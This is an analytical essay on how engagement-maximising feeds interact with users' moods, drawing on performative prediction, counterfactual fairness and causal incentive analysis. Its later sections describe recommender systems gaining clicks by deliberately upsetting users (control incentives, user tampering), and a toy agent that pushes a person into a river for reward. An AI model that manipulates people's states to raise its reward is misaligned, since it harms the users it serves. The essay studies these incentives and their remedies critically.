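Releasing a new model takes time and money. A large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year, according to Farina and Perdomo's *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026). The paper's faster method requires a convex loss and a number of releases roughly proportional to the number of model parameters. That might suit a small model, but a neural network that ranks posts can have millions of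 parameters, and its loss is generally not convex.

Other researchers have relaxed the theorem's limit on sensitivity. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitably adjusted retraining can converge even when the model strongly affects the data, as long as the data also contain a small signal that the model does not change. In a feed, a person's lasting interests might provide that signal. Convergence would not show that the resulting feed was good for anyone's mood.

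### Moods that have not settled

The basic framework of performative prediction treats the data as depending only on the current model, as if people always had time to adjust fully before the next retraining. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that the framework does not specify how long this adjustment takes. Drivers may adapt to a navigation system within hours, while borrowers may need years to adapt to a bank's model.

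Someone who was upset yesterday may still be upset today, even if the feed has changed. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, allow for this with a transition map, which gives the next distribution of data from both the current distribution and the current model. In the two-mood example, if a share u of users are upset now, the share in the next session is

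Tr(u; s) = (1 − u)(0.1 + 0.5s) + u(0.4 + 0.4s)

Their equivalent of a stable model is a stable pair of a model and a distribution. The model must be the best one for that distribution, and the distribution must stay the same while the model is in use. In this example, the pair is a forecast of 0.414 and a population in which 41.4% are upset, as before.

If a platform keeps one feed in place, each session shrinks the gap between the current and settled shares to at most 30% of its size, so three sessions remove more than 97% of it. A platform that retrains weekly on people who visit daily can therefore treat moods as settled. If a platform retrains after every session, moods do not have time to settle, and the upset share rises more slowly. Starting from the settled neutral feed, the share would go from 0.143 to 0.212, 0.265 and 0.305, instead of the 0.240, 0.304 and 0.345 it would reach if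 moods settled before each retraining.

Memory also makes the condition for convergence stricter. Brown and colleagues define sensitivity so that it covers changes in both the model and the current distribution, and they require

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

With squared loss, the theorem requires this sensitivity to be below 0.5 rather than 1, and they give an example in which retraining fails above that limit. The sensitivity in the two-mood example is exactly 0.5, so the theorem as stated does not apply. Retraining still converges, because each round shrinks the distance from the stable value by at least 20%.

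Brown and colleagues also studied a platform that waits for people to adjust before each retraining. Waiting can take more time overall but require fewer retrainings. In one simulation, three groups of loan applicants learned of new lending rules at different speeds. People who open an app once a week are like the slowest group, since their moods still reflect an older version of the feed.

Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss after people have settled, supposing that the platform uses the same model indefinitely. In the two-mood example, the neutral feed still has a lower loss than the stable one, so adding memory does not make the stable model optimal.

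Both versions assume that only the model changes how people respond. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) also lets outside causes change the distribution map over time. This is clearly necessary for moods, because news, weather and illness affect them too. Retraining can prolong the effect of an outside event. Suppose terrible news leaves 80% of users upset just as the platform retrains its stable model. If the platform had kept that model, the share would have returned to within a percentage point of 41.4% after three sessions. But the new model fills 80% of slots with outrage items, which keeps 64% of users upset until the next retraining and 55% after that.

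### What a platform can measure

The theory also assumes that the platform observes the outcomes it predicts. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a feed records clicks only on the items it shows. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining on only the observed outcomes can undermine the convergence guarantee. The paper's alternative trains against the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps the model within a limited distance of the true stable one.

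Surveys in the feed would have the same problem if upset people were less likely to answer. Suppose every calm user on the platform from the first retraining example answered, but only half of the upset users did. The platform would underestimate how many people were upset and therefore show fewer outrage items, so the mistake would happen to help. If calm users were the ones who ignored the survey, the platform would show more outrage items than it did with the accurate model.

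Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map. To collect one, researchers would have to deploy many models and record how people responded to each, which could be expensive or unethical. Most studies use simulations, often built by adding an invented response to real data. None of the experiments on Facebook and X measured how moods changed as a platform repeatedly retrained its model, so nobody knows whether users' moods are sensitive enough to a real feed to exceed the limit for convergence.

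## Counterfactual fairness applied to a mood

A feed that shows outrage items to people who are upset and neutral items to people who are calm treats people differently because of how they feel. Computer scientists have devised formal tests for unequal treatment, mostly with race and sex in mind. A feed passes the weakest test, fairness through unawareness, if mood is not one of its inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter standard, under which a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute been different. A feed that treats people differently by mood fails this standard even without using mood as an input. But when the attribute is a mood, the policy that upsets people most can also meet the standard.

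### The definition and the red car

Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other recorded facts about a person, U for the background causes that the model leaves unexplained, and Ŷ for the decision. The decision is counterfactually fair if, for anyone with X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other value a′ that the attribute could take. Here Ŷ(A←a′) is the decision the person would have received with the attribute set to a′. Both sides condition on the same facts, so the comparison is between one person's actual and hypothetical treatment, not between two groups.

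Working out the hypothetical side takes three steps, which Kusner and colleagues adopt from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the person's background causes, U, from the known facts about them.
2. Action: set the attribute to a′, discarding the equation that normally determines it.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on the attribute, including the decision, while keeping U as inferred.

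The main illustration in "Counterfactual Fairness" is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer cannot observe aggression, so it uses car colour to predict accidents.

Suppose, for illustration, that a driver's taste for red cars is X = A + U, where U is aggression and A is 1 for members of a particular race and 0 for everyone else. For a member with X = 3, abduction gives U = 2, and setting A to 0 lowers X to 2. An insurer that charged in proportion to X would have charged the same driver a third less had they been of another race. Its prices are counterfactually unfair, even though it satisfies fairness through unawareness. An insurer that charged in proportion to X − A would set the same price in both cases,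 because X − A equals U, the driver's aggression.

The fair insurer has to know each driver's race to subtract its effect. In the linear version of the example, Kusner and colleagues prove that ordinary regression makes this correction by itself if it is given both colour and race. Deleting race from the data makes the prices unfair.

A simpler way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the attribute A does not affect. Lemma 1 in the paper states that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of A. Changing A alters only its descendants, so a decision based on other variables stays the same. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the fair insurer uses colour, a descendant of race, but subtracts race's contribution. Kusner and colleagues warn that a descendant's dependence on the attribute will not generally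 disappear.

Non-descendants can be scarce even when the attribute is race. Using a survey of 21,790 American law students, Kusner and colleagues judged that race and sex had affected both entrance-exam scores and earlier grades, so none of the observed data could be used under Lemma 1. They instead assumed a causal model in which race and sex did not affect a student's knowledge, and used the model to estimate that hidden quantity. Predictions of first-year grades based on this estimate were slightly less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 instead of 0.873.

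Such estimates are only as good as the assumed equations. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), a later note by one of the paper's authors, gives two models that no experiment could tell apart but under which different predictions count as fair.

### From race to mood

*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) applies the definition to recommender systems and lets each user specify which of their features are sensitive. A user could reasonably specify mood. In the causal graph of the loop, the sensitive feature A is then the mood in session t, Mₜ, and the decision is the recommendation in that session, Rₜ.

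The test works as intended on the myopic feed in the two-mood example. An upset user lingers over angry replies and gets an outrage item. If the same user were calm, they would not linger, and the feed would show a neutral item. The feed is therefore counterfactually unfair, even though it has no mood field. This test is far more useful than fairness through unawareness for detecting implicit conditioning.

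Researchers who have extended the definition to repeated decisions assume that the attribute never changes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do so in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, as do Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*. The second paper also assumes that only exogenous variables can cause the attribute.

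Both papers use data from a trial with patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a program used a patient's reported pain and opioid use to choose between a short automated call, a longer one and a live call with a counsellor. The protected attributes included ethnicity. Wang and colleagues worried that Hispanic patients, who often report less pain than they feel, would get fewer live calls.

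In that trial, mood would be much more like the pain score than like ethnicity. Pain varies from week to week, the program was supposed to respond to it, and the calls might change it. Wang and colleagues put pain among the patient's changing "state" variables, which a fair policy may use after removing the influence of ethnicity. Treating mood as the protected attribute puts it in a part of the model designed for things that stay fixed.

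Other work on long-term fairness also treats sensitive attributes as fixed. *Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) acknowledges that some of them change, but treats them as fixed because people stay in the same order, as they do with age. This isn't true of mood, since the calmer of two people today may be the more upset tomorrow. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) calls its own assumption of a fixed attribute controversial, because the boundaries of social categories are unclear and shift. That objection is about how society classifies people, not about changes in a person, such as the change in mood a feed can cause within an evening.

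### The arrow that the test removes

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, state explicitly that the action step removes any arrows into the protected attribute. In the usual graphs, no arrows point into race, so there is nothing to remove.

Some protected attributes have causes. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of marital status, which depends on gender because there are more widows than widowers. The paper's procedure also erases the causal arrows into the attribute. A bank that audited its lending this way would lose nothing important, because the bank did not cause its applicants' marital status.

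When the attribute is a mood, one of the erased arrows comes from the feed. Suppose Monday's outrage items leave someone upset on Tuesday. The test compares what the feed shows this person on Tuesday with what it would have shown them had they been calm for some unspecified reason. It does not measure whether a different feed on Monday would have left them calm, so it misses the harm at issue, which is that the feed upset them. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use for repeated decisions goes further by holding all past decisions fixed in the hypothetical case.

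In the two-mood example, it is possible to calculate how often the feed was responsible. Consider users who were calm, saw an outrage item and were upset in the next session. The chance that such a user would have stayed calm after a neutral item is what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity. Under two assumptions it equals

(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 5/6

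where 0.6 is a calm user's chance of becoming upset after an outrage item and 0.1 is the chance after a neutral one.

The first assumption is monotonicity, which here means that no calm user would become upset after a neutral item but stay calm after an outrage item. Suppose that, of 1,000 calm users who see an outrage item, 600 become upset, and that 100 would have become upset if all 1,000 had seen a neutral item instead. By monotonicity, those 100 are among the 600, so the outrage item caused the other 500 cases, or five in six. Without monotonicity, some of the 100 might be among the 400 who stayed calm. The outrage item would then have caused more than 500 of the 600 cases, so five in six is a minimum.

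The other assumption is that there is no confounding, meaning that the feed did not select outrage items for people who were about to become upset anyway. This holds in the example because its probabilities describe the effects of the items themselves. On a real platform, researchers would need to assign items at random or adjust for whatever influenced the feed's selections.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk, since this makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused the injury. The outrage item multiplies a calm user's risk by six. Yet a feed that shows outrage items to everyone is counterfactually fair, because changing a user's mood would not change what the feed shows.

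Some philosophers and computer scientists define counterfactuals without removing any arrows from the causal graph. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep every equation and explain a different outcome by different starting conditions. They developed the method because it is unclear what changing someone's race would mean.

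A counterfactual that changes only the starting conditions would keep both the causal arrow from Monday's feed to Tuesday's mood and the rule that chooses what the feed shows. If that rule is to show everyone outrage items, no starting conditions lead to a neutral item. A calmer Tuesday could then be explained only by something else in the person's life going better. Blaming the feed requires comparing its rule with a different one.

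### What the feed may still use

Under Lemma 1, the amount of data a feed can use depends on which moods the platform protects. If it protects a user's mood in every session, almost no data remain, because nearly all the behavioural data descend from the first session's mood. The feed could still use the user's age, country and language, but it might have to ignore even the time they opened the app, since upset people may log in at different hours.

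In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) raise a similar objection about the screening of calls to child-welfare hotlines. They argue that fairness definitions based on changing a protected attribute either rule out important information, such as a family's history, or require a complete causal model that nobody knows how to build.

A platform could instead copy the fair car insurer by estimating how much mood contributed to each click and subtracting it, leaving only the person's lasting tastes. This would require measuring mood, so a company that had never recorded how its users felt would have to start in order to treat them fairly.

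Protecting only the current mood is much less restrictive. Tuesday's mood cannot affect Monday's clicks, so Lemma 1 allows Tuesday's feed to use them. But those clicks partly reflect Monday's mood, and moods persist, so the clicks can still indicate Tuesday's mood.

Suppose the feed in the two-mood example ignores a user's mood at the start of the current session and shows outrage items to anyone who was upset in the previous one. In the long run, users see outrage items in two-thirds of the sessions they begin upset and one-fifth of those they begin calm. The feed is still counterfactually fair with respect to current mood, because changing how someone feels now would not change what they see now. It leaves users upset in 37.5% of sessions, compared with 33% under the myopic feed, which is not counterfactually fair.

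The unequal rates are compatible with counterfactual fairness because, as Silva emphasises, it does not imply demographic parity, which requires decisions to be equally common in each group. In this example, the earlier mood influences both the current mood and the recommendation, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other.

### Protecting the causes of a mood

Kusner and colleagues anticipated something like this loophole in 2017. They expected any set of protected attributes to include the causes of those attributes, a property they called ancestral closure. In their example, if race is protected and a mother's race is a cause of it, then the mother's race should be protected too.

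This would rule out the feed that uses the previous session's mood, since that mood helps cause the current one. But the previous recommendation also helps cause the current mood, so the feed's past outputs would become protected attributes. A fair feed would have to make the same choice whatever it had shown before. It could not avoid repeating a video, and if its outrage items had upset someone, it could not switch to something gentler for that reason.

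Closure would not reveal the harm either. A feed that always shows outrage items does not depend on its past recommendations, so it would remain counterfactually fair even if all of them were on the protected list.

Researchers disagree about whether the definition requires closure. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) read closure as an explicit requirement and found that almost all the models in the literature assumed it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) criticises closure as very stringent because it rules out associations that arise from shared history rather than from the attribute itself. Silva answered that closure "was never a fundamental property" of the definition, and took responsibility for a confusing paragraph in the original paper. He thinks people must decide for themselves which attributes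 to protect, and may leave a cause of a protected attribute unprotected if that seems right.

Silva is correct about the formal definition, which does not mention the causes of A. A platform can therefore avoid the absurd result by leaving its past recommendations off the list of protected attributes. If it also leaves off earlier moods, the feed that responds to the previous session's mood passes again, but if it protects them, the feed loses nearly all its behavioural data.

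### When the feed's rule is part of the model

The car insurer can change its prices without changing how race affects people's taste in cars, so an auditor who has estimated that effect can reuse the estimate to check next year's prices. But a feed's rule is one of the equations that produce both its users' moods and their click histories. A new rule changes the relationship between them, so the auditor's old estimates may no longer hold.

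Suppose part of the ranking estimates a person's lasting interest in angry politics by counting their clicks on outrage items and subtracting the clicks attributable to mood. Under the myopic feed, upset users click an average of 0.30 outrage items per session, while calm users click none because the feed never shows them any. An analyst therefore subtracts 0.30 for each session when the user was upset, which removes mood's average effect on the estimate.

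The platform then switches to a feed that shows everyone outrage items half the time. Upset users now click 0.15 outrage items per session and calm users click 0.05, so mood accounts for only 0.10. Subtracting the same 0.30 as before makes upset users look less interested in politics than they are, so the recommendations again depend on mood, but in the opposite direction.

Coston and colleagues describe a related problem with the data used to train risk assessments. If an investigation makes a family less likely to be reported to the hotline again, families that were often investigated will look safer than they would be without intervention. They therefore define counterfactuals over decisions rather than attributes, and estimate the risk to a family without an investigation. The equivalent for a feed would be to estimate how a user would feel after a different recommendation, the comparison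 that the action step leaves out.

Kusner and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that a prediction can, over time, alter the causal relationships it relies on. They write that describing this formally would require long-term data on the prediction's use, many assumptions about how society changes, or both.

### Four policies compared

The table applies the test to four simple policies in the two-mood example, with the current mood as the protected attribute.

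| Policy | Counterfactually fair? | Users upset in the long run | Clicks per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outrage | Yes | 75% | 0.25 |
| Always neutral | Yes | 14% | 0.117 |
| Outrage only when upset (myopic) | No | 33% | 0.18 |
| Outrage only when calm | No | 50% | 0.10 |

The two fair policies have the highest and lowest shares of upset users, with the unfair ones in between. The policy that gets the most clicks is fair, and it also upsets the most people. It passes because outrage items earn more clicks in the long run from calm and upset users alike, so a far-sighted feed has no reason to distinguish between them. (Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem that connects this kind of fairness with a system's incentives.)

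A feed that shows everyone the same mixture of items is counterfactually fair, whatever the mixture. But if it shows outrage items more than about 29% of the time, it will upset more people than the myopic feed does.

Enforcing the test could do harm. Suppose a regulator finds the myopic feed unfair and requires it to treat calm and upset users alike. With a third of users already upset, a feed that still maximised the next click would switch to outrage items for everyone, as in the retraining example. The share of upset users would rise to 75%, and the feed would pass the regulator's test.

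These results depend on invented probabilities, and in another example the fair policies might also be the best for people's moods. But one example is enough to show that we cannot infer a feed's effect on their moods from its fairness.

### Replies in defence of the test

The definition of counterfactual fairness still makes sense for a mood, and every step of the calculation works if each session has its own mood variable. Mood may even suit the definition better than race does. An experimenter can cheer someone up with music, whereas critics doubt that anyone can coherently imagine changing a person's race while leaving the rest of their life intact. However, the test's answer for a mood leaves out the effect of the earlier feed.

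Another reply is that the test need not forbid every response to mood. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair if it would have been the same had the attribute differed only along the unfair pathways. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often because they applied more often to departments with low admission rates. They consider the effect of gender through choice of department fair, but would consider a direct effect on the decision unfair.

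Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness for Recommender Systems*, apply counterfactual fairness to recommendations. Race can influence what people buy through their cultural background, and they argue that few would object to a shop recommending chopsticks to East Asian customers. Recommendations based on stereotypes are more objectionable. Their method treats each influence of race as unfair unless a legitimate intermediate variable accounts for it.

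A platform could classify the effects of mood in the same way. If an upset person searches for calming music, the path from mood through the search to the recommendation seems legitimate, while the path from mood through lingering over angry replies to a post that provokes outrage does not. To apply the test, an auditor would set mood to calm along the second path, leave it at upset along the first, and check whether the recommendation changed.

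The distinction is useful, but people may disagree about where to draw it. Kusner and colleagues suggested that an applicant's choice of course could be acceptable because it was under the applicant's control. A search for calming music is also a choice, but the feed may have created the need for it. Sorting the paths into fair and unfair also does not restore the arrow from Monday's feed to Tuesday's mood, because all these paths start at the mood and lead forwards. Zhu and colleagues mention that earlier recommendations can distort users' behaviour, but they treat this as one way race affects behaviour, and the recommendations do not change anyone's race.

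The test can also reject policies that are good for people. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (Beigang, 2020) gives the example of a transport department that predicts accident rates from driving ability before issuing licences. The prediction is counterfactually unfair because a severe visual impairment affects driving ability, but using it seems reasonable.

The equivalent for a feed would be a helpful response to distress. Suppose the two-mood example had a third item, perhaps a breathing exercise, that soothed upset users but irritated calm ones. After seeing it, an upset user would have a 0.2 chance of being upset next session, compared with 0.4 after a neutral item. For a calm user the chance would be 0.3, compared with 0.1. A feed that showed the exercise to upset users and neutral items to calm ones would fail the test because it responds to mood,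 but it would reduce the share of upset users to 11%. Showing everyone the same fixed mixture of the two items could not get the share below 14%.

Beigang's own remedy does not transfer well to moods. He proposes that an attribute may influence a prediction by no more than its real effect on the outcome. Being upset raises a user's chance of clicking an outrage item by 0.20, so a model that predicts exactly that increase would satisfy the proposal. But the myopic feed uses such predictions to choose outrage items for upset people, so an accurate model of someone's vulnerability can make it possible to exploit them.

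The most important reply is that counterfactual fairness was never meant to measure welfare. Silva stresses that it restricts what information a prediction may use, but not what the prediction is for. Predictions made by flipping a coin would satisfy it. He also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them, and says that decisions require considerations beyond the usual definition. When a reviewer of the 2017 paper asked about discrimination that continues after a fair decision, Kusner and colleagues answered that their proposal covered only what the decision itself could change.

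Even for race, counterfactual fairness does not guarantee a good outcome. Silva describes a business owner who gets a loan on fair terms but faces prejudiced customers, and who may end up struggling with debt. The bank did not put the owner in the group those customers dislike, whereas a feed can put people into the emotional state that the test treats as given, then pass the test by treating them the same as everyone else. Lookahead counterfactual fairness, a later criterion, applies to the state a decision leaves a person in.

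A platform could therefore truthfully report that its recommendations are counterfactually fair with respect to mood while keeping three-quarters of its users upset. The report would be evidence that the feed did not single out upset people, but not that the feed was harmless.

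## The incentive to respond to a mood and the incentive to control it

A feed can be counterfactually fair with respect to mood and still get extra clicks by upsetting people. Everitt and colleagues distinguish an incentive to respond to a variable from an incentive to control it, and show how to look for each by tracing arrows in a diagram.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with decision nodes for the system's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the system can observe before it chooses, and all other arrows show cause and effect. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utility nodes.

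In Everitt and colleagues' recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the utility is clicks. Two structure nodes represent the user's opinions, one before the posts influence them and one after.

Everitt and colleagues suggest, without data, that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The two-mood example has the same structure, with mood in place of opinion. Monday's item is the decision, Tuesday's mood is a structure node, and the clicks on both days are the utility.

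### When the best policy has to be unfair

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision when that variable changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that a protected attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. If one optimal policy ignores the attribute, engineers can use that policy without losing any reward.

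This goes further than the lemma by Kusner and colleagues, which shows only when unfairness is possible. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) illustrates the difference with the university that predicts applicants' grades. In the example, the predictor receives each applicant's gender and high school. Gender adds nothing to the prediction once the school is known, so an optimal predictor can ignore it. Knowing the school improves the prediction, and the school depends partly on race, so the predictor has an incentive to respond to race but not to gender.

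The test for a response incentive follows the same reasoning. It removes the arrows into the decision from any observation that cannot improve it, then checks whether a path still leads from the attribute to the decision. In a feed, such a path runs from the user's current mood through their opening clicks to the decision. The university could remove the path from race by withholding the school's name, but withholding opening clicks from a feed would remove some of its best evidence of what people like.

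### When changing a mood pays

A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the system can gain reward by influencing it. "Incentive" here describes what earns reward and does not imply that the system wants anything. The formal definition uses Everitt and colleagues' method for isolating a mediator's effect. It starts from an optimal policy and changes only the variable's value, setting it to what a different decision would have produced. The variable has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some such change alters the expected reward.

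Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect the variable or the variable cannot affect the reward, so replacing the variable's value with the one a different decision would have produced does not change the reward. To show that a path is enough, they construct a case in which each variable on it copies the one before and the reward is 1 if the decision is 1. Replacing the variable's value with the one a decision of 0 would have produced then cuts the reward from 1 to 0.

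"Admits" means that the incentive exists for some set of numbers that fits the diagram, though it may not exist for the numbers that describe a particular feed. In the variant of the two-mood example where a feed can get equally many clicks from calm and upset users, the diagram still has a path through mood, but the feed gains nothing by changing the mood. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that even when the incentive is real, a recommender could learn user tampering but may never do so.

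By the two theorems, a response incentive requires a causal path from the attribute to the decision, while a control incentive requires one from the decision to the attribute. A system can have an incentive to respond to race but not to control it, since no decision affects race. It can have both incentives for Tuesday's mood, since Monday's decision affects that mood, which then affects Tuesday's decision.

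### A calm user on Monday

Suppose a calm user opens the feed on Monday, and it will show an outrage item on Tuesday whatever happens. If Monday's item is neutral, the user has a 0.1 chance of being upset on Tuesday, and the expected clicks on Tuesday's item are 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12. If Monday's item is an outrage item, the chance of being upset is 0.6 and the expected clicks are 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.22.

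In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other affects it in every other way. In the table, one copy of Monday's item sets what appears on the screen and the other sets Tuesday's mood.

| Item on the screen | Item that determines Tuesday's mood | Monday's clicks | Tuesday's clicks | Total |
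|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Neutral | Outrage | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Outrage | Neutral | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Outrage | Outrage | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Only the cases in the top and bottom rows can happen. Showing the outrage item instead of the neutral one gains 0.08 clicks, so the best policy shows the outrage item. The middle rows split that gain into two parts. Keeping the neutral item on the screen but giving the user the mood that the outrage item would have produced raises the total from 0.24 to 0.34. This increase of 0.10 clicks is what Judea Pearl called the natural indirect effect. Showing the outrage item without its effect on mood lowers the total by 0.02, so the gain comes entirely from the change in mood.

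The definition of a control incentive uses the same comparison, starting from the optimal policy in the bottom row. If Tuesday's mood is replaced with the mood a neutral item would have produced, the total falls from 0.32 to 0.22, so Tuesday's mood has an instrumental control incentive. Monday's item can affect Tuesday's clicks only through mood in this example, but on a real platform that path would account for only part of the item's effect.

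Now suppose Tuesday's feed chooses its item after seeing how the session opens. Because Tuesday is the last session that counts, the feed shows outrage items to upset users and neutral items to calm ones. Tuesday's mood therefore has a response incentive. Monday's best choice is an outrage item for everyone, so Monday's mood has no response incentive and Monday's decision is counterfactually fair. An auditor testing for this kind of fairness would find Monday's decision fair even though it upsets people, and would find Tuesday's decision unfair because it responds to the resulting mood.

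### Rewarding predicted clicks

The control incentive depends on two arrows, one from the posts to the user's state and one from that state to the reward. A platform can hardly stop posts from affecting people, so Everitt and colleagues propose changing the reward. They would train a separate model of the user's original preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. Changing the user would then not increase the reward, but choosing posts that suited them still would. The model must predict how the user would respond without the effects of earlier posts. It could, for example, be trained on people's responses to posts shown in isolation.

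How well this works for a mood depends on what counts as the original user. In the two-mood example, a model of a calm user predicts more clicks on neutral items, so the feed shows only those and users are upset in 14% of sessions. A model of an upset user predicts more clicks on outrage items, and a feed based on it leaves users upset in 75% of sessions.

Training on single posts does not avoid the problem if the model cannot distinguish users' moods. As in the retraining example, even a neutral feed leaves enough users upset that outrage items get more clicks on average, so a model trained on those users would make the feed show everyone outrage items. This feed has no control incentive over mood, but it makes the same choices as the far-sighted feed, which does have one.

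Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date when people change on their own. If someone independently becomes interested in politics and starts clicking on occasional political articles, a system using the old model will still recommend few of them. To avoid this, engineers would need to simulate how the person's interests would have developed anyway, without relying on behaviour that the recommendations may have influenced. Kasirzadeh and Evans think nobody yet understands natural changes well enough to separate them from changes caused by recommendations.

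Their objection is stronger for moods, which can change overnight. The platform could keep the model current by retraining it on recent clicks, but this can bring the incentive back. Monday's posts change the user's mood, the mood changes the clicks, the clicks change the model, and the model sets Wednesday's reward. A system that plans as far as Wednesday can again gain by upsetting people on Monday. To prevent this, the platform would have to ensure that the system never planned past the next update.

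*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more flexible version of the remedy. In its terms, a part of the world is "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. The method rewards a decision only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. It calculates the reward by giving that part a default value that does not depend on the decision. The default can be the current value, the value given by a simple rule for how that part changes naturally, or the value a trusted policy would have led to. The model of the original user is a special case in which the default never changes.

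In one of their tests, a program has to fetch an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary program pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10, while a program trained with the new method takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person is already in the river, the second program takes the short path, even when it pushed the person in by accident, as happened when the researchers made it move at random a tenth of the time.

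A feed trained this way would keep up with changes in mood, which removes much of the objection about outdated models. It would also exploit an upset mood that its own earlier posts had caused. In the two-mood example, today's item affects later clicks only through mood, so a feed that ignores that path maximises only the next click. Every version of the method therefore turns the far-sighted feed into the myopic one. This reduces the share of sessions in which users are upset from 75% to 33%, which is still more than twice the share under neutral items.

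The remedy also depends on clicks that nobody can observe. Carey restates it as a reward for the clicks a user would give after seeing "inert" posts that left their opinions unchanged, but the same user has already seen the real posts. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments can identify such effects over a single step but not, in general, over several. A platform would need further assumptions about how users change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used assumptions of this kind in 2022 to forecast preference shifts, and their forecasts were least accurate for the policy that shifted users' preferences most.

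### Effects that nobody rewarded

Removing a system's incentive to control people does not stop it from changing them. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grew more interested in any topic they saw, and came back more often after good recommendations. The researchers designed the reward so that the system gained nothing by changing users' preferences but could still gain from their loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with winning people over through good service. All three ways of setting the default preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

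The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variable is "stable", meaning it is unlikely to be harmed unless something targets it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. Mood is probably less stable. The browser extension in the 2024 experiment on X was not rewarded for making people angry, yet it made them angrier by adding hostile posts.

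Carey defines a third kind of incentive, the impact incentive, to cover side effects. A variable has one if every optimal policy moves it more than a set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the movement earns any reward. A diagram allows an impact incentive whenever the variable and the reward are both descendants of the decision, even if no path to the reward runs through the variable. The myopic feed fits this definition because it has no control incentive on tomorrow's mood but still leaves more people upset than a feed of neutral items would.

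A platform could discourage such effects by penalizing the system for moving people's moods away from the baseline. This gives the system a control incentive on mood again, since it now gains by keeping mood near the baseline. Carey considers the penalty more suitable when designers know how the variable ought to behave and want to prevent all drift, including drift that other people cause. Ignoring effects through the variable is better when designers are worried about manipulation but welcome natural change.

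The penalty is easier to measure if it compares groups instead of individuals, because the platform doesn't need to know how any one person would have felt under a different feed. It could show the baseline feed to a random sample of users, survey them and everyone else, and compare the shares who were upset. *Constructive Alignment* measures its proposed limits on preference shifts in a similar way, as a distance between two distributions. In the two-mood example, suppose the baseline is neutral items and the limit is ten percentage points more upset users. A feed that gave everyone the same mixture could then contain about 15% outrage items.

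### More than one decision

The theorems cover a single decision, but a feed makes thousands. The calculation for the calm user avoided this problem by fixing Tuesday's item in advance. Fixing the other decisions this way can mislead, because a real system would adjust them. An alternative is to treat the whole policy as one large decision, but this no longer shows which decision an incentive belongs to. Everitt and colleagues describe both approaches in *Incentives from a causal perspective*.

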